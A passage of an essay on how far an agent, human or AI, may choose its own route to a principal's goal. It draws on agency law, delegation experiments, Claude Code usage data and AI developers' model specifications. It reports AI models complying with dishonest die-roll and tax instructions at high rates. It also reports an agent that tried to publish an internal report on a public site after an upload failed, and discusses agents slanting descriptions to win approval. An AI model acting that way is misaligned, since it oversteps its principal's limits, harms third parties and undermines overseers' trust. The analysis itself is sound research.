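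Justice Alito, dissenting, thought the majority had misdescribed the case. English had admitted that McCoy killed the victims, which is only one element of first-degree murder, and had argued strenuously that he lacked the necessary intent. Alito also noted that McCoy's new lawyer had implied at oral argument that English could have argued about intent alone, provided he said nothing about who fired the shots. Alito wrote that the supposed right then came down to the difference between two very similar statements to the jury. He has a fair point that English would have had to change little, but a small difference in method can be exactly what a client cares about, and McCoy had objected all along to having a lawyer call him the killer.

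Few clients are as clear about what they want as McCoy was. The Court distinguished his case from *Florida v. Nixon*, an earlier case in which a lawyer had also conceded guilt. Nixon was generally unresponsive when his lawyer discussed strategy, and neither approved the plan nor protested, so the Court found that the lawyer had not overridden any objective of his. A lawyer may also make many decisions without the client's advance knowledge or consent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Defendant’s Sixth Amendment Right to Autonomy in Maintaining Innocence*, these include which objections to raise, which jurors to select, which motions to file and which witnesses to present.

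A client's silence thus leaves the lawyer considerable freedom, but it doesn't prove the client is indifferent. Nixon complained about the concession, but only after his trial. We also can't judge from cases like these how common such preferences are, because clients who are happy with their lawyers' methods have no reason to go to the Supreme Court.

### Setting a goal and leaving the rest to a machine

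Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested what people do when an objectionable route pays better, in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in all. They published the studies in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes the methods and results.

The main task was simple. Participants saw the outcome of a die roll and reported it, and a higher reported number earned them more money. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it. The researchers varied how those participants instructed the machine:

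| How participants reported the rolls | What they had to specify | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | The number rolled | 95% |
| Through a machine that followed rules | Which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Through a machine that learned from examples | Whether to train it on an honest player, an occasional cheat or one who always reported a six | About half |
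| Through a machine that pursued a goal | A point on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

With the goal scale, between a third and a half of participants cheated as much as they could.

A participant who moves the scale to maximum profit never tells the machine to report a six after a two. But pay depends only on the number reported, so the machine can increase the profit only by reporting falsely, and the participant benefits from a lie without having to specify it. With the rule-based machine, participants had to write the lie down to cheat, and only about a quarter did so.

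Most participants evidently cared about the means, or at least about their own part in the cheating, enough to give up some money. The same lie brought the same reward in every version of the task, so people with no preference about means should have cheated just as often when they reported the rolls themselves as when they delegated, but nearly all of those who reported their own rolls were honest. This counts against reading the last row of the table as showing that more than four-fifths of people don't care how they get their money.

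The goal scale seems to have let them avoid that scruple. Rahwan says that using AI creates "a convenient moral distance" between people and their actions. In later studies, participants wrote instructions in their own words. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who asked the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

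This participant was not indifferent to means, since they hoped for a particular one but preferred not to ask for it. Such an instruction puts an agent in an awkward position, because the principal may want the objectionable route and also be ready to disown it. The same instruction might also come from someone who sincerely wants the agent to be honest and is only joking about money.

Some of the cheating may not have been deliberate, because a participant who chose a point near the profit end may have been unsure what the machine would do, and so accepted a risk of lying without deciding to lie. The task is also weak evidence of how wide a range of means people would accept, because lying was the only way to make more money. Participants never had to say, for example, whether they would let the machine take money from another participant.

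The researchers also compared how people and GPT-4 responded to these instructions. Both complied with honest instructions more than 96 percent of the time. In the die-roll task, people complied with fully dishonest instructions 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 93 percent. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 showed a similar pattern. These models are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

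The difference affects how to interpret a vague instruction. Someone who says "I don't care how" to a human assistant can rely to some extent on the assistant's scruples, and may leave the limits unstated for that reason. A principal whose agent complies with nearly everything has to state the limits. The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was a user instruction that explicitly forbade cheating in the task. But a principal who is using a vague goal to avoid blame does not want to add such an instruction.

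Companies also set goals of this kind. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development mentions a ride-sharing app whose pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to relocate in order to create an artificial shortage and raise fares. The company had probably given the system only a vague profit goal, not an instruction to cheat. Nobody could tell from that goal alone whether the company had hoped for something like this or would have forbidden it.

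### Approving and interrupting an agent

Records of how people use AI agents cover many more tasks than the experiments do, and most of them involve no temptation to cheat. Much of the published data comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concerns Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software for its users.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, which include what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. They made only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

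This looks very much like limited indifference. Users left most of the details to Claude but usually chose the approach themselves, which is also a choice of means. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant with no experience of the programming language Python has Claude write a script to reconcile accounts. The accountant spells out the rules that the script has to apply, and notices when it gets a special month-end case wrong. Such a person probably has very firm opinions about the accounting but none about the code.

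Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with about five for a novice. Some users may leave decisions to Claude because they don't know how to make them, but if that were the main reason, we might expect novices to leave the most decisions to it. The comparison isn't conclusive, since experts may write instructions that take more steps to carry out.

Approvals are harder to interpret. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked permission by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most requests were probably for routine, harmless commands, but users may also have been willing to approve almost anything.

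In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. If the testers had approved the command because they didn't mind what Claude ran, the number of earlier requests should have made little difference. The decline looks more like what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

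The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was introducing an automatic check to replace most permission requests. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a click on "approve" as evidence that someone has considered a route and accepted it.

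Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude presents for approval. A plan sets out the whole approach while it is still easy to change, so it is probably easier to judge than one command among hundreds. But users may reject a plan because Claude has misunderstood what they want, not because they dislike its approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often people object to means alone. Still, with a rate this high, it is hard to believe that most users will go along with whatever the agent proposes.

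Many users also approve steps in advance. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point used a mode that skips permission requests or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

Users who switch off permission requests come closest to saying "I don't care how" and acting on it, but some of them seem to have wanted protection and found the requests too tiresome. Gusto, for example, adopted the automatic check because constant requests were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Other users may have switched the requests off because they had learned from long experience that Claude's commands were usually sensible. These users are relying on a prediction about which routes Claude will take, and they might react badly if it proved wrong.

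Interruptions provide some evidence that they would. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users let the agent work for long periods without approving each step, but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. Blockchain News reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same span, the share of turns in which users interrupted rose from about 5 percent to about 9 percent.

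These users are like Frankfurt's driver, who lets the car coast but stays ready to steer. They no longer check every step, but they still watch the route the agent takes. Usage counts don't show why someone interrupted, which may have been to add information or to save a task that was about to fail. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since anyone who disliked the agent's methods had probably stopped using it long before.

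### Whether anyone accepts every route

It would be hard to show that people who delegate are indifferent to all means. A researcher would have to give people the outcome they asked for, make sure they understood how the agent reached it, and find that they were content even when the means hurt their interests or were repugnant to them. None of these studies did this. The die-roll participants accepted one kind of lie for a small reward, and the users who switched off permission requests had not yet seen what they were permitting.

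An incident inside Anthropic illustrates what such users might be permitting. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automatic check blocked this and asked the user what to do next. Publishing the report there would have let colleagues read it, but it is hard to imagine that even an employee who had switched off every permission request would have been satisfied.

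Limited indifference has much better support. Commanders, clients and users of coding agents all leave many choices to their agents, especially technical details that the agents understand better than they do. The evidence on where their indifference stops is weaker. The comments on Rule 1.2 suggest that clients care about expense and harm to other people. The die-roll experiments suggest that many people care less about honesty towards others when they can profit from a lie without asking for it. An agent limited only by what its principal would tolerate would have to lie for most of the participants who used the goal scale.

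## Taking any reasonable route

People who delegate leave several routes open but seldom say what the limits are, so the agent has to work them out. Under the reasonable-route standard, the agent reads the instruction and its purpose as a reasonable person in its position would, and may take any route consistent with that reading. American courts have long applied a similar standard because they often have to decide whether an agent acted within the authority the principal gave it.

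The best-known summary of their rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and law professors. Courts often cite it, though it is not a statute. It defines agency as a relationship between persons, so it does not directly govern AI systems. But an AI agent with a deposit to recover faces much the same problem as a human one, and judges and lawyers have worked on that problem for far longer than AI developers have.

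### The scope of an agent's authority

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority for an act if it reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wishes it to act that way. The belief must rest on the principal's "manifestations," meaning what the principal has said or done. Under section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, this authority covers acts that the principal has designated or implied, and also acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives." The agent must judge which acts these are by what it reasonably understands when it decides how to act.

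This solves a problem that the plan standard could not. Looking up the booking number is incidental to asking for the money, so the agent may do it even though the principal never planned for it.

The casebook illustrates the limits with a request to repair some brakes. Must the owner expressly authorise using a half-inch socket and turning it counterclockwise? At the other extreme, does the request authorise opening a laboratory to invent new braking technology?

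The answer to both is plainly no. A repair doesn't require a laboratory, and no reasonable person would infer from the request that the owner wanted to pay for one, even though the laboratory might eventually produce working brakes, perhaps better than the old ones. Similarly, the casebook says that someone delivering a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, but not a gaming system.

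Under official comment d to section 2.02, it is natural to assume that a principal who wants something done also wants the agent to take the necessary steps and "proceed in the usual and ordinary way." The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*, in which the court relied on this comment. Homeowners had hired roofers to buy and install shingles. The roofers opened packages that carried terms of sale, including a clause that sent disputes to arbitration. The court held that the clause bound the homeowners because accepting the terms was incidental to buying the shingles and reasonably necessary for it.

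The homeowners had probably never thought about arbitration, and some might have refused if the roofers had asked. The presumption applies anyway, because it fills the gaps in a principal's plan with what people usually do.

In a harder example from the casebook, a photographer authorises a business manager, Anne, to endorse and deposit checks from publishers. One check has a notice on the back that endorsing it releases all claims against the publisher. Anne believes that she has no authority to make such agreements. The casebook leaves students to decide whether she could release the claims, but she seems to lack actual authority to do so, because she doesn't believe that the photographer wants her to release them, as the definition requires.

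Yet Anne couldn't deposit that check without endorsing it, just as the roofers couldn't install the shingles without opening the packages. The cases most plausibly differ in what people expect. Many purchases come with terms of sale, but few people expect to give up a legal claim by depositing a check. An agent that discovers such an unexpected consequence has a reason to stop, even if continuing is the only way to finish the task.

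### What makes a reading reasonable

Under Section 2.02, if the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, a reading that reflects this meaning is reasonable, even if the wording is odd. If the agent doesn't know, it should read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, considering its duty of loyalty to the principal and the context, including any circumstances of which it has notice. The agent's understanding of the principal's objectives must also fit what the principal has said and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances.

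These judgments can change during a task. Under another section of the Restatement, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Suppose the principal asks for the refund on Monday and on Wednesday forwards the venue's offer of a spring date. A bank dispute was arguably within the agent's authority on Monday but probably isn't on Thursday, even though the principal hasn't withdrawn the request.

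DeMott, a law professor who served as the Restatement's Reporter, describes the agent as an extension of the principal in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015). The agent must interpret instructions faithfully, in light of the principal's present wishes. The words of the instructions are evidence of those wishes, so an agent that knows the principal wants something else can't defend what it did by saying the words allowed it.

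One of DeMott's examples is *Johnson v. Priceline.com*. Priceline invited customers to name a price for a hotel room of a certain quality in a certain area. It accepted an offer only if it could get the room for less, and it kept the difference without telling them. The customers got the kind of room they had asked for at the price they had offered, so Priceline had done what they literally requested. DeMott notes that an agent who makes an undisclosed profit from the principal's transaction commits an ordinary breach of duty, but the customers lost because the courts held that Priceline was not their agent. Priceline could keep the profit, as a hotel selling them the same rooms could have, because it was not acting on their behalf.

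DeMott also contrasts agents with fiduciaries who act as substitutes, such as trustees, who must serve someone's best interests. An agent can read a request in light of its purpose but isn't entitled to change that purpose, even to improve it. If the principal wants a refund and the agent thinks a credit towards another party would be better, the agent can say so but shouldn't arrange the credit instead. The principal must also be able to step in. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot measure were not agents of the state's people, partly because they "answer to no one" about which arguments to make.

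The Restatement lets a principal restrict the agent's choice of means. Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within its authority and to comply with all lawful instructions about what it does for the principal. If the principal writes "Email them, don't phone," the agent must not phone, even if a call would be sensible. To that extent the law applies the plan standard. The agent still has to read "Please email the venue" reasonably to decide whether it is an order or only a suggestion.

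When an agent's loyalty is in question, the law requires more than a reasonable reading. If the venue offers the agent a commission to accept half the deposit, section 8.06 lets the agent take it only if the principal consents to that act, or to acts of that type, after the agent has disclosed every material fact. This is close to the endorsement standard, but it requires the principal's actual consent, not just a good guess about it. American agency law therefore uses something like all three standards, and the reasonable-route standard applies in the many cases that involve neither an explicit instruction on the point nor a conflict of interest.

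### What AI developers ask of their models

In March 2026, OpenAI explained that its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave, covers underspecified instructions, especially in agentic work, where it expects a model to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects." Filling in details autonomously is the reasonable-route standard, and the requirement to control side effects limits it, because a route can be a fair reading of the request and still have effects that nobody asked for.

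OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI now asks the model to respect the purpose of an instruction as well as its wording, and to look for other signs of what the person wants, much as section 2.02 does. It also forbids the model to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. For example, an agent whose principal has told it not to phone the venue may not have a second agent make the call. This rule enforces the principal's plan, but the agent must read the prohibition reasonably to see that it covers the second agent's call.

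Other passages in the Spec draw on the endorsement standard. The model should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, such as a user about to send an angry email. But it should not "treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision" that the user has already made. It may use the prediction as a reason to speak up, but not as permission to act. The Spec warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. These limits apply DeMott's distinction between an extension and a substitute to software.

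Controlling and communicating side effects used to be a root-level principle, which users could not set aside. In the October version it is a user-level principle, which they can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, judged it to make no practical difference. The change does, however, turn a rule that binds the model whatever the principal wants into a presumption about what the principal wants, like comment d, which holds until they say otherwise. A related rule, still at root level, requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

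The Spec also contains limits that have little to do with interpreting the user's request. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists minimising harm as one of the five values and says it includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. Another value, care, includes attention to the people affected and to relevant social and professional norms. Developers who build on the model can also narrow its options, since users direct its work only within the developers' constraints. If the company that supplies the refund agent has ruled out bank disputes, the agent can't file one, even if a reasonable reading of the user's request would allow it.

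In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Anthropic says that any other instruction should be consistent with both the letter and the underlying spirit of the constitution. This rule calls for a reasonable reading of Anthropic's own text. Anthropic also wants Claude to be helpful while remaining broadly safe, ethical and compliant with its guidelines. These conditions restrict routes that a user might gladly endorse, much as "lawful" restricts the duty to obey in section 8.09.

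The constitution gives reasons for the values it describes, which should help with cases it doesn't cover, as a commander's statement of intent does. Someone who knows why a rule exists can often tell whether it covers a new case. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. The law's reasonable person is a bit of both, a character whom courts invoke when no rule settles a case.

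### Filling gaps in a way others can check

A principal could try to avoid all this by giving the agent less discretion. The legal scholar Robert Sitkoff (2013) considers this inadequate, because writing instructions even for every contingency the principal foresees is almost always infeasible. The reasonable-route standard lets the principal write one sentence and still expect the agent to cope with a full mailbox or a change in the venue's refund procedure.

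Outsiders can also apply it. To decide whether a phone call was reasonable, a court or an auditor needs the request, the earlier messages and whatever else the agent had notice of, but doesn't need to know what the principal would have said about phone calls. Bernstein's worry that a defendant could easily invent a very specific intention afterwards therefore has less force here. A principal who later says that "refunded" never included a bank dispute would have to show that the agent knew this, or should have inferred it.

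OpenAI has tried something similar for its own Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow the Spec. Because the Spec is public, other people can also compare a model's conduct with it. They will find lapses, since OpenAI concedes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

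Reasonable people may split evenly on whether a request for a refund covers a bank dispute, but the legal standard doesn't require one right answer. The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) held that if an agent adopts a reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous instruction, and the principal meant something else, the principal must bear any resulting loss. The agent can therefore act on any reasonable reading, even if it isn't the one the principal had in mind.

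This gives principals a reason to write clearly. Because the standard judges only the agent's conduct, an agent can meet it in full while its principal doesn't get what they intended. A principal who has lost the hall they wanted for the spring may take little comfort in knowing that the agent read the message sensibly.

The agent can choose, among reasonable routes, the one that would do the least harm if it has misread the principal. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) recommended controlling side effects, staying within bounds and expressing uncertainty as ways to limit the impact of a model's errors. An email to the venue is safe in this sense because the principal can send another if they meant something else.

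A second difficulty is that some principals want unusual things. One might prefer to lose the 2,000 dollars rather than trouble a manager who has just been bereaved, but an agent that follows the reasonable person's reading will write to the manager anyway. Section 2.02 partly resolves this, because a meaning the agent knows takes priority over a reasonable person's reading, and section 8.09 lets the principal impose almost any lawful restriction by stating it. So the standard fails only principals whose unusual wishes are neither stated nor apparent from the context, though principals may leave a wish unstated because they don't realize it is unusual.

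An AI agent that remembers earlier conversations could learn some of these wishes. The new Model Spec encourages models to use such context but, in Mowshowitz's summary, not to overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request. Both cautions seem right. For example, an agent that was once asked not to phone a grieving florist should not take that as a request to stop phoning businesses.

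Relying on custom causes the most trouble when the agent is an AI. Comment d presumes that the principal wants the agent to proceed in the usual way, but custom doesn't cover some of the routes an AI agent could take. For example, it could write to all forty of the venue's employees within a minute, tailoring each message to what that person has posted online. No human assistant could do this, so there is no custom about whether assistants may.

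A defender of the standard can reply that custom only creates a presumption. Where there is no usual way of doing something, the agent cannot rely on comment d and must find its authority in the principal's words and objectives. Unfamiliar routes would then be harder to justify, which is sensible for the forty messages. Applied strictly, though, the same reasoning would count against an agent that read three hundred cancellation policies in a few seconds to find the best argument for a refund, and it is hard to see why anyone would object to that.

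It helps to ask which familiar act has similar effects on other people. Sending the forty messages is rather like arriving at the venue with forty friends, each of whom has looked up a different member of staff. Reading the policies is like spending an afternoon in a library. The comparison won't settle every case, because an act can resemble several others and people will disagree about which resemblance matters. Here the standard gives much less guidance than it does about email and phone calls, and the agent may have to ask the principal.

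### The refund by a reasonable route

An agent asked to get a 2,000-dollar deposit refunded is clearly authorised to email, and phoning is just as usual. Phoning is doubtful only if the principal has told the agent to write. Even then, if the recipient's mailbox is full and the refund deadline is that evening, a reasonable person might conclude that the principal cared more about the money than about how the agent asked for it. That conclusion would not be reasonable if the principal had said "Don't phone."

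The misaddressed email also passes the test, because the agent understood the request correctly, chose an ordinary way to carry it out, and erred only in execution. Agency law deals with carelessness through a separate duty of care, and a test of whether the agent read an instruction reasonably cannot show that a success was lucky.

For most principals, a request for a refund doesn't authorize the agent to forge a certificate, since no reasonable person would infer from the request that they wished to commit fraud. The answer is less clear when the principal only hints at cheating, as one participant in the die-roll experiments did. If the agent knows that its principal means the hint as a request to cheat, that reading is reasonable under section 2.02. Under section 8.09, the agent has no duty to comply, because the instruction isn't lawful, but the section doesn't require it to refuse.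 The prohibition has to come from elsewhere, such as the law of fraud or the developer's rules, since interpreting the principal doesn't settle what the agent owes the venue.

Whether the request covers the bank dispute depends heavily on timing. If the agent has not yet asked the venue for the money, a dispute is neither necessary nor the usual first step, so it falls outside the request. If the venue has ignored the principal's letters for a month, a dispute looks much more like an incidental step, because asking has failed and the objective is still to recover the money. The agent must also be able to make its case to the bank honestly. If the contract made the deposit non-refundable and the principal simply changed their mind, the dispute might require a false statement, and it would then have the same fault as the certificate.

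In the remaining case, the principal hopes to book the hall again in the spring. If the agent knows this, opening a dispute is unreasonable because it would spoil that plan. If the agent doesn't know, the answer depends on what it had notice of, and the more it can easily find out, the fewer of its mistakes count as reasonable. A human assistant with access to the principal's email would not normally read years of it before chasing a deposit, but an AI agent can search it for the venue's name in seconds, so a reasonable AI agent should probably do that before taking a step the venue will resent.

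But the principal may have thought about the spring without writing it down. Then no search would reveal the plan, and a dispute after a month of silence would still be a reasonable route. The principal would have the 2,000 dollars but no hall, and could not fairly complain about the agent.

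## Taking a route the principal would endorse, and when to ask

The principal who lost the spring booking could not fairly complain that the agent had misread the request. But they would have said no if the agent had described the bank dispute, and under the endorsement standard that alone makes the dispute the wrong route. The standard protects wishes that the principal never stated and that no reasonable reader could have guessed, but it requires the agent to find out or predict what the principal would say.

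### Before, hypothetically or afterwards

A principal can consent to a route before the agent takes it, or approve it afterwards. Approval is hypothetical when nobody asked the principal, but they would have agreed if someone had described the route to them beforehand.

Consent, what the principal would have approved beforehand, and what they approve afterwards can give different answers about a single bank dispute. Suppose the agent opens the dispute on Monday without asking the principal, who wants the spring date and would have refused. On Thursday the venue goes bankrupt. By Friday the principal is delighted to have 2,000 dollars back when other customers will never recover their money. They did not consent and would not have approved on Monday, but they approve wholeheartedly now. Another principal, furious with the venue, would have agreed at once on Monday. The bank sides with the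 venue and charges a fee, and by Friday this principal is sure that they would never have allowed the dispute.

Consent is the easiest of the three to check. Agency law already requires it when an agent's loyalty is in question. Under section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), the principal may say that they don't wish to hear the facts the agent would otherwise have to disclose. They may also consent to a whole type of act, if acts of that type would ordinarily come up in the relationship.

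With this kind of general consent, a principal could let the agent open a dispute whenever a seller has ignored two letters. The agent would then need to ask much less often. But the principal would be agreeing without knowing the details of any particular case, and might not think of the spring booking until it was too late.

Hypothetical approval covers everything that nobody asked about. It is close to Lumer's test, which is whether a person would have acted the same way if they had known about a complication beforehand. But nobody can observe hypothetical approval, so an agent with only a few old messages to go on may have to guess.

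### Ratification

Agency law has a detailed doctrine of ratification, which is a principal's approval of an act after it is done. *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), a Ninth Circuit appeals decision about text messages, quotes the definition in section 4.01 of the Restatement: "the affirmance of a prior act done by another." A ratified act has the same legal effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority.

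Under the Restatement's official comments, ratification does not bind a principal who did not know the material facts, unless they were aware of that and ratified anyway. Under a comment on section 4.06, a principal takes that risk if they knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, but ratified without investigating. In the Restatement's example, an agent buys a chandelier without authority. The principal knows it came out of an old building but approves the purchase without inspecting it, and so bears the risk that it needs expensive rewiring.

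The court applied this test to Click Media, which paid other firms to find customers for lenders. One of those firms, AC Referral, sent Flemming Kristensen an unlawful text message advertising loans. Kristensen argued that Click Media had ratified the messages by accepting their benefits without looking into AC Referral's methods. Click Media knew that AC Referral might use text messages, and their contract required AC Referral to obey the law when sending them. The Ninth Circuit held that these facts did not amount to ratification, because texting is a common form of marketing and Click Media had no reason to check whether AC Referral was breaking the law.

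By the same reasoning, a principal who keeps the 2,000 dollars knowing only that the money arrived has not ratified the forged certificate. But if the principal reads "refunded on medical grounds" and knows that nobody was ill, they have good reason to ask what the agent sent.

The principal must also approve something specific. DeMott's *Ratification* describes *Siener v. Zeff*, in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without authority and stole the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that compensates people whose lawyers cheat them. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by accepting this payment, but a Colorado court held that accepting it did not clearly amount to ratification. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction, similarly requires "a conscious and affirmative decision"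 to approve the agent's acts. The principal need not announce that decision, because according to DeMott a court may infer consent when a principal knowingly keeps the benefit of what the agent did.

A principal who ratifies a transaction also becomes liable for the means the agent used to secure it, such as false statements to the other side. For example, a principal who knows the agent used a false certificate to get a refund cannot accept the refund and disclaim responsibility for the certificate.

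Yet ratification doesn't always free the agent from liability. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, an agent lends out the principal's money without authority, and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the borrower's bankruptcy because the money would otherwise be lost. In American law, the agent is still liable to the principal after this filing. People often accept what someone has done on their behalf because undoing it would be worse, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they liked the route.

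### Approval coloured by success

DeMott compares the right to ratify to a financial option, because the principal can wait to see how the market moves before deciding whether to be bound. This is valuable to the principal, but it makes ratification a poor measure of the agent's judgment. The principal with the bankrupt venue approves of the dispute because of a bankruptcy that the agent did not foresee. An agent that learned from such approvals would learn to take risks and hope for a good outcome.

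Keil dismisses a "So be it" after the event as "a mere rationalization," because the person's intention was settled before they acted. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a related complaint about how people judge AI systems. "Intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed, and nobody can observe it directly. Unless people fix the relevant intention independently of the outcome, they can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards. Misalignment then becomes an untestable explanation for every failure.

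Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People might reasonably have called the system aligned, given the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone judging by consequences would have to relabel the system as misaligned. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an act by what people could have known when it took place.

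The same relabelling can also happen after a success. A principal who is pleased with a result can easily persuade themselves that they meant it all along.

This is a convincing case against judging a route by whether the principal approves of it afterwards. It is a weaker objection to hypothetical approval, because we can ask what the principal would have said on Monday, knowing only what was known then. The law similarly determines actual authority by what the agent reasonably believes when it acts. But hypothetical approval is hard to establish afterwards, because a principal who tries on Friday to say what they would have thought on Monday already knows how things turned out.

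An agent can make this easier by writing a short note before it acts. The note might record that the principal has complained about the venue four times and hasn't mentioned future bookings, and that they might object if they wanted to use the venue again. The note doesn't prove what the principal would have said, but the agent wrote it before anyone knew the result.

A principal's approval afterwards is still good guidance for the next task, even though it doesn't show that the agent was entitled to act as it did in this one. People sometimes discover what they can accept only by seeing it. For example, a principal may find that they don't mind their agent being blunt with businesses.

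### An agent that shapes the answer

An agent that needs approval has a reason to describe its route attractively. It could describe the same dispute as "I can get your money back by Friday through your bank" or as "I propose to tell your bank that the venue is wrongly keeping your money, which may end your chances of booking there again." Section 8.06 forbids the agent from hiding the risk to future bookings, but the agent still chooses what to mention first and how strongly to put it.

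Großmann describes a slower effect, performative target shift, in which the actions of AI systems may change the preferences and values by which people later judge those systems. A principal whose agent opens a bank dispute over every late refund may, after a year, regard disputes as the normal way to deal with a business. The agent's prediction that the principal would approve would then be correct partly because its earlier disputes had changed the principal's view.

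Requiring approval to be free of the agent's influence would rule out flattery and concealment, but some influence is unavoidable because nobody can approve a route that nobody has described. A more usable test is whether the principal would still approve if someone opposed to the route, such as the venue's manager, had written the description. An honest email passes easily. The bank dispute passes if the principal is finished with the venue, but not if they want to return. The test doesn't address slow changes in what people find normal, and it is hard to see how any test applied to one request at a time could.

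### How much the principal should know

Approval means little if the principal knows almost nothing about the route, but we can also imagine them knowing too much. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, addresses this problem in *Approval directed agents*, his proposal for agents that act on predicted approval, which is copied on the reference website Arbital. He points out that what someone would say after thinking for a very long time might be surprising, because the thinking could change their priorities or even convince them that they were living in a simulation. He suggests asking what the person would say after a few hours, which is close enough to ordinary life that their values and beliefs should not drift far.

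It seems better to assume that an "informed" principal knows only what the principal already knew, such as their hopes for the spring, and what the agent knew or could have found out with reasonable effort. This is roughly the information the two would have had between them if the agent had asked. If the informed principal also knew about Thursday's bankruptcy, they would have endorsed the dispute on Monday, and the agent's luck would be mistaken for good judgment.

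### Endorsing a wrong to somebody else

Some principals would gladly endorse the forged certificate, and the die-roll experiments suggest that such principals may not be rare. With a principal like this, the forgery meets all three forms of the endorsement standard.

A defender can say that this correctly describes what the principal intended. The principal wanted the money by any route that worked, and got it. But the agent also needs to know what it may do, and a principal cannot permit it to defraud a third party such as the venue, because the principal has no authority to waive the venue's right not to be defrauded.

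An agent following the endorsement standard needs a separate limit on how it may treat other people, and the principal's enthusiasm should not relax that limit. The limit should depend on what those people are entitled to. The venue is entitled to honest dealing, which rules out the forgery, but it is not entitled to keep money that it owes. Requiring the approval of everyone the route affects would be too strict, because the venue's manager might object to the bank dispute as well as the forgery, even if the venue owed the money and the bank's rules allowed the dispute. An agent that needed such approval could hardly collect a debt.

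### Agents that choose what an overseer would approve

In 2014, Christiano proposed an alternative to giving an AI system a goal and letting it find the means. In his proposal, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer called Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent maximises how good the human operator would consider the action "upon reflection."

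This procedure applies the hypothetical form of the endorsement standard. A goal-directed agent with a badly specified goal may pursue it by means that nobody wants. But Christiano expected an agent with a slightly wrong idea of Hugh's approval to be merely inert in most cases, and he thought Hugh could prevent deeper misunderstandings by approving of the action "consult Hugh." He also saw that the agent might be less useful. If Arthur knew exactly what Hugh would say, Arthur would just be following Hugh's instructions and could do no better than Hugh's judgment allowed.

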